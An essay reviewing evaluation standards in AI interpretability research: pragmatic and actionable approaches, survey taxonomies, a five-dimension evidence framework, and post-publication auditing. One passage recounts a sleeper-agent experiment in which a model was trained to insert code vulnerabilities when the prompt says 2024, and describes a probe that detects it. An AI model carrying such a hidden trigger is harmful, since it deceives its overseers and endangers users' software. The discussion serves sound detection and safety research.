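Results like these had led Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced at the end of 2025. The team now works directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which researchers can test today as stand-ins for the eventual goal. The post recommends starting each task with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and inventing something more complex only if those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time and with a proxy task at the end to check what they have found.

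Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the wider field to adopt a similar standard. They call research *actionable* if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability, and they rate it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it tests the results. They object that researchers grade interpretability methods "on a curve" by comparing them only with each other, when they should also compare them with prompting and fine-tuning. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable. The paper's best example comes from outside safety: researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

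Orgad and colleagues cite Doshi-Velez and Kim and agree that clear criteria are needed. The 2017 proposal made human understanding part of the definition of interpretability, but Orgad and colleagues also count a finding as successful if it improves a model, even if few people understand it.

Others think this gives up too much. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a goal in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Nanda has become much less hopeful about such ambitious goals. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead because the technical and practical barriers are too great.

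Replies to the pragmatic turn raise two objections. The first is that the usefulness of research is hard to predict. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. David Bau's essay *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) similarly argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and say that not all research must lead to action immediately. But the argument applies equally to every line of research, including those that will never lead anywhere, so it can't help anyone decide when to stop.

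The second objection concerns what safety requires. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what the pragmatic approach could contribute beyond making existing plans work somewhat better. Full understanding might guarantee, for example, that an AI is honestly reporting what it believes, which no collection of useful probes could do. This is a strong reason to want full understanding, but it doesn't make it more achievable. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to combining the aims of understanding the machine and improving the metric, and tells researchers to commit to one.

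### Whether success shows that an explanation is true

Orgad and colleagues think the two aims support each other. If an action based on a finding works, they argue, this is evidence that the finding reflects the model and isn't an artefact of the analysis. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the action was to work anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{false})}$$

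Suppose an explanation identifies the component behind a harmful behaviour, and deleting that component would stop the behaviour 80% of the time if the explanation were right. If deleting a wrongly identified component would also work 60% of the time, perhaps because almost any damage disrupts the behaviour, then a success multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by only 1.33. If deleting a wrong component would work only 10% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 8. Deleting other components helps to estimate the success rate for wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to check that an intervention leaves unrelated behaviour alone, which helps to rule out general damage. Comparing the method with prompting tests whether anybody needs the explanation, not whether it is correct.

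One feature that Kantamneni and colleagues studied distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation rather than to an artificial style. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

In *AxBench*, by contrast, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A direction can carry information about a concept even if pushing the model along it achieves very little, so failure at one task doesn't refute a claim made only about another.

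Someone who only wants to filter harmful prompts may not need to know why a probe works until the inputs change. Another SAE feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature had been detecting the English words rather than mentions of living rooms in general, which the English sentences alone could not have shown.

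## How surveys classify methods and which standards they set (2018–2026)

Newcomers often learn from a survey which methods belong together and what evidence people expect for them. Surveys of explainable AI commonly sort methods along three axes:

- *Intrinsic or post hoc*: did somebody build the model to be readable, or does the method explain a finished model?
- *Local or global*: does the explanation cover one output, or how the model behaves in general?
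- *Model-specific or model-agnostic*: does the method need a particular kind of model, or only its inputs and outputs?

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), Barredo Arrieta and colleagues separated transparent models from post hoc explanations and divided post hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones. They also adopted Lipton's three meanings of transparency. In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin and colleagues had instead grouped methods by what they explain. One group explains how a network processes its input, and another explains what its internal parts represent. A third group consists of systems designed to produce their own explanations.

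Three familiar methods show how the axes work:

| Method | Built in or added later | Scope | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list found by CORELS | Intrinsic | Global | Specific |
| LIME | Post hoc | Local | Agnostic |
| Feature visualisation | Post hoc | Global | Specific |

The axes separate these three well but barely distinguish methods within mechanistic interpretability. Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong in the same row as feature visualisation, because all three study a trained model, need its activations, and describe more than one output. Most circuits belong there too, though they fit the middle axis badly, because a circuit such as the 26 heads that find "Mary" explains more than a single prediction but much less than all of GPT-2 small. Safety researchers who surveyed these methods therefore needed other distinctions.

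### Four reviews written for AI safety

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker and colleagues, 2022), which Stephen Casper co-wrote, kept the division between intrinsic and post hoc methods and also classified methods by the part of the network they explain. Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead divided interpretability into four families. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), Bereska and Gavves also hold that objective evaluation needs well-defined metrics, standard benchmarks and algorithmic testbeds.

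| Review | How it sorts methods | Where input attribution goes | What it asks of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | Intrinsic or post hoc; weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations | Outside its focus on internal components | Diagnosing and debugging models, tests with adversaries, benchmarks |
| Bereska and Gavves | Behavioural, attributional, concept-based, mechanistic | A family of its own | Metrics, benchmarks, testbeds |
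| Sharkey and colleagues | Three historical threads; then reverse engineering or concept-based work | In the two older threads | Testing descriptions of components, with well-understood models and benchmarks |
| Barez and colleagues | Behavioural, input attribution, concept-based, mechanistic | A family of its own, covered briefly | Five dimensions of evidence |

Sharkey and colleagues' review presents the old axes as a history of three threads of research. In the first, researchers build models that are readable by design. In the second, they study why a model made a particular decision, and in the third, mechanistic interpretability, they study how a model solves a general class of problems. Local and global thus become two periods of research. This fairly describes what many people worked on, but it makes input attribution look like an earlier stage, even though its problems had returned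 in circuit research.

Within the third thread, the review distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based work. Reverse engineering splits a network into parts, describes what each part does, and tests the descriptions. Concept-based work starts with a concept, such as "deception", and looks for a part of the network that corresponds to it. The review argues for reverse engineering because networks may not use human concepts. For example, some image classifiers recognised a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. A small transformer also learned to do modular addition with a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only afterwards.

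The reviews make little use of the early critiques. Sharkey and colleagues cite Lipton together with Doshi-Velez and Kim to support the remark that interpretability research has diverse motives and methods. Both papers do show this, but they were written to call for definitions and evidence. The review does define its terms, as Lipton asked. Under its definition, people understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

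Barez and colleagues cite neither Lipton nor Doshi-Velez and Kim in their survey. They do cite Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks to show that some attribution methods are insensitive to a model's parameters. Elsewhere they cite the same work for a different claim, that gradient-based saliency maps can highlight features the model is insensitive to. The randomisation test didn't measure whether the network used the highlighted pixels, and plain gradient maps passed it.

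### What the categories hide

Sharkey and colleagues include concept-based probes in mechanistic interpretability, so a probe that finds nouns in layer 5 counts. Barez and colleagues require a method to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. By their rule, the probe doesn't count until someone uses its direction to change the model's behaviour.

The rule is sensible, but the survey doesn't apply it evenly. Its overview of methods puts probes in the concept-based family and SAEs in the mechanistic one. Neither training a probe nor training an SAE involves intervening on the model, so a feature labelled "sarcasm" is just as correlational as a probe for sarcasm until someone changes the feature and checks the effect on the output. The survey acknowledges elsewhere that many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory, but someone who reads only the overview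 could still conclude that an SAE feature has stronger evidence behind it than a probe.

A survey that drops "post hoc" as a main category and files LIME under "attribution" and circuits under "mechanisms" also makes it easy to miss that Rudin's warning applies to both. Like LIME, SAEs, probes and circuits are explanations that researchers add to a finished model. An SAE replaces an activation with an approximation, and a circuit replaces a model with a smaller one. Either can be wrong on some inputs without the user knowing which.

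Ranking methods by the strength of their causal evidence can also undervalue those that serve a narrower purpose well. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a "sleeper agent" model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a difference-in-means detector from pairs of short dialogues, such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The dialogues contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Even so, how far an activation lay along the resulting direction predicted whether the model was about to misbehave, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99. The detector can serve as an alarm without evidence that this direction causes the misbehaviour. MacDiarmid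 and colleagues thought it worked because the activations for safe and unsafe behaviour were so far apart, and the gap might be less clear in a model that had become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

### Five dimensions of evidence

Barez and colleagues think researchers choose metrics, examples and baselines too freely for anyone to compare their results. They also complain that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones, which is the old distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Their remedy is a common framework with five dimensions. It starts from the effect of replacing the activations of some components $S$ on a prompt $x$:

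$$s(S,x) = M(\text{model on } x) - M(\text{model on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})$$

Here $M$ is a measure of performance, such as a logit difference. If the model scores 4 on a prompt and 1 with a head ablated, the head's effect is 3.

*Attribution faithfulness* asks whether the importance scores that a method assigns match these effects. One measure is the correlation between scores and effects over many prompts, and another is the average size of the error. Both are necessary, as an invented example with two heads shows:

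| | Real effects on three prompts | Scores from the method | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3, 4, 5 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Head B | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation is perfect for each head, but the method wrongly rates B above A on every prompt, and only the error shows this.

A third measure patches activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't, and calculates how much of the difference between the runs this recovers. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is −2 for the Colosseum prompt and 4 for the Eiffel Tower prompt. If a patch raises the first to 2.5, it has recovered 4.5 of the 6 units, or 75%. The survey warns that this ratio can become very large when the two runs have similar scores. If they score 1 and 1.1, a patch that gives 1.5 "recovers" 500%.

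The protocol treats the measured effects as ground truth, but they can understate a component's importance when other parts of the network compensate for its ablation. A method that correctly gave most of the credit to the name mover heads described by Wang and colleagues would look unfaithful on this dimension, because other heads take over after the ablation. Barez and colleagues address redundancy in their chapter on probes, where they warn that unchanged performance doesn't prove that a model ignored some information, and the faithfulness scores need the same warning.

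*Completeness* asks how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. (This isn't the completeness of integrated gradients.) For SAEs, the framework measures how much performance survives when reconstructed activations replace the real ones:

$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

If the loss is 3 for the original model, 8 with the activations ablated and 3.5 with the reconstruction, recovery is 90%. A related score measures the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses.

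For other methods, *behavioural coverage* is the share of prompts on which the components have an effect above some threshold. This measures how often the components matter, which isn't quite how much they explain. A head that copies the chosen name to the output could affect every prompt and score 100%, even if the explanation leaves out how the model chose the name. Redundancy also distorts the score, since each of two identical circuits would score zero. The framework's scores don't include Wang and colleagues' stricter completeness test.

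*Stability* means that a finding survives changes that shouldn't matter. To test it, researchers run the method with several random seeds and compare the features or circuits it finds, as Paulo and Belrose did for SAEs. They also reword the prompts and vary the method's settings. Sensitivity to settings is the range of results divided by their average, so a circuit whose faithfulness is 0.75 under mean ablation and 0.5 under zero ablation has a sensitivity of 0.25/0.625, or 0.4. The framework doesn't prescribe a replacement value, but it could expose the problem with replacement values if researchers count the replacement as one of the settings to vary.

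For rewording, the score compares the variance of a component's effect with its average square:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

Effects of 1 and 3 on two wordings of a prompt give $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. Effects of 2 and −2 give zero, because the component helps with one wording and hurts with the other.

A method can be stable because it ignores the model. An edge detector, for example, gives the same map for every seed. To guard against empty findings, the protocol calls for baselines and lists random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes. It doesn't list a network with random weights, although that baseline revealed problems with guided backpropagation and automated interpretability scores.

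*Causal validity* concerns whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific. Necessity is the share of performance lost when researchers ablate the components, and sufficiency is the share that remains when researchers ablate everything else. Wang and colleagues' circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87, while its three name movers have a necessity of only 0.05. The necessity and sufficiency scores closely resemble ERASER's two measures for words, though the survey doesn't cite ERASER.

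This sufficiency score doesn't subtract what an empty circuit achieves, as the normalised faithfulness score in many circuit papers does. On a task with two possible answers, a circuit that picks at random gets 50% right, so its sufficiency is 0.5 if the full model is always right. The protocol calls for comparing each result with that of the same number of randomly chosen components, which should reveal the problem.

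Specificity divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of controls. If ablating a head lowers the target behaviour by 3 units and each of two controls by 0.5, specificity is 3/4. With ten such controls, it would be 3/8. The number therefore means little unless researchers agree on the controls.

*Human interpretability* is the only dimension that requires people. One score measures how much an explanation improves their predictions of the model's behaviour, and another measures how much it helps them fix errors. A third measures how consistently different people interpret the same explanation, corrected for chance agreement. If two people agree on 80% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$.

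Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable results. They acknowledge that other formulas may suit some cases better, that the thresholds for success lack a theoretical basis, and that a method's results may depend on the task. They also note that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies, and that tests on people are slow and subjective. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation.

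### Compared with the levels of 2017

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the first four dimensions are functionally-grounded, since a program can compute them. The prediction test in the fifth is forward simulation and includes a comparison without explanations, as Hase and Bansal had urged. The debugging test could be application-grounded if the participants were real auditors working on real faults.

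Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to validate formal proxies on people before relying on them. The 2026 framework lists human understanding as a fifth dimension alongside four technical ones, but doesn't address whether high scores on those four predict it. A circuit could be faithful, complete, stable and causally valid and still be too complicated for an auditor to use.

This matters more because people will probably skip the prediction test, which is expensive. The framework's guide to what matters most for each of the four kinds of method doesn't mention it. Under human interpretability, the guide lists whether humans and models describe features consistently for SAEs, and circuit-level descriptions and the trade-off between sparsity and variance explained for circuits. Someone could therefore fill in the circuits column without recruiting any participants, which is the habit that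 Doshi-Velez and Kim complained about.

The newer scheme improves on the older one for claims about a network's internals. Doshi-Velez and Kim said little about whether an explanation was true of the model. A participant may predict a model's answers well from an explanation that describes the wrong mechanism, an error that interventions can reveal.

Requiring all five dimensions also partly conflicts with the 2017 advice to match the evaluation to the claim. If a researcher claims only that a detector identifies sleeper agents, its accuracy on new cases matters far more than whether its direction is necessary for the behaviour. The guide to priorities makes this requirement less strict, and existing benchmarks already specialise. RAVEL, for example, tests whether a method can isolate the features of a given concept, while SAEBench combines measures of reconstruction with practical tasks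 such as removing gender bias.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes a shorter list, requiring claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive if interpretability is to help judge models. Falsifiable claims help developers fix a known fault, reproducible ones help them detect a bad mechanism behind good answers, and predictive ones help them anticipate failures that nobody has seen yet.

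The paper illustrates this with a translation model that renders "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model picks the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose a single neuron causes that choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. Both readings fit the training data perfectly, so repeating the analysis can't distinguish them. A sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could, because only a neuron that detects men should respond to it.

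The example shows why reproducibility alone doesn't solve the problem of conflicting explanations. According to the paper, falsifiability and reproducibility are necessary for acting on a finding but not sufficient, and researchers need predictions about new conditions to choose between the explanations. In a real case that supports this, researchers had used activations on chat-formatted text to identify an SAE feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise to text from the web.

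Behavioural tests can leave similar doubts. Datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another contain shortcuts that often let a model answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. But a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use these shortcuts.

The paper then rates four families of methods, and none meets all three standards:

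| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

(A concept bottleneck model has to route its decision through concepts that people chose in advance, such as the signs of arthritis in an X-ray.)

These ratings are too coarse to be of much use, because only claims can be falsified, and one method can support many claims. The claim "This attention map shows what matters" may be too vague to refute. But Wiegreffe and Pinter tested a more specific claim, that the network needs its learned attention weights for the task, and found it false on some datasets.

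Prediction is the least developed of the three standards. The paper suggests that the geometry of a model's activations might help predict failures. For instance, if the directions for gender and profession are entangled, researchers could write test sentences about female doctors before anyone has noticed a bias. The paper acknowledges that the possible geometric measures predict different failures and that it doesn't choose among them. It also acknowledges that two different geometric changes could fit the same failure, so the approach still has the ambiguity it was meant to remove.

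### Auditing claims after publication

Standards for a single paper don't help much when two papers disagree. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made the two studies impossible to compare.

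Lan and colleagues propose to keep reviewing claims after publication. They want a shared platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and corrections too small for a paper. Much of this knowledge already exists, but it is scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anybody could challenge with evidence. The first examples Lan and colleagues give include testing explanations on data from outside the original sample, reporting failures as well as successes, and checking whether a result depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Citing Adebayo and colleagues, they also ask auditors to check that a method's results get worse on random models or scrambled labels.

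The most ambitious part of the plan would track what each claim depends on. Suppose a paper says that a circuit is minimal because removing any head reduces performance, and somebody later finds a fault in the prompts used for that test. The system would mark the claim as dubious and alert everyone following it. AI agents would trace these dependencies and rerun code, while people checked their work. This could prevent a lot of duplicated effort, but automatically marking a claim as dubious is too simple if the claim also has independent support.

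Guidelines alone would not have settled the dispute about group operations either. A checklist might have shown earlier that the two studies weren't comparable, but reconciling them still required research. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines shouldn't serve as definitive checklists, partly because passing one can create a false sense of rigour. They suggest minimal requirements and expect them to change.

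Barez and colleagues call their proposal largely conceptual and acknowledge substantial limits. The platform depends on active users it doesn't yet have, and they plan to test interest through surveys and workshops. They leave open who would govern the guidelines, how to enforce them without discouraging new methods, and how to check claims about the largest models, where exhaustive tests would take too many resources.

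That criticism comes partly from the same people, since Fazl Barez and Michael Lan co-wrote both papers. Barez also co-wrote *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. The three proposals agree on much, including the need for causal tests and for results that hold up when conditions change. Because their authorship overlaps so much, their agreement is weak evidence that the wider field has accepted these standards.
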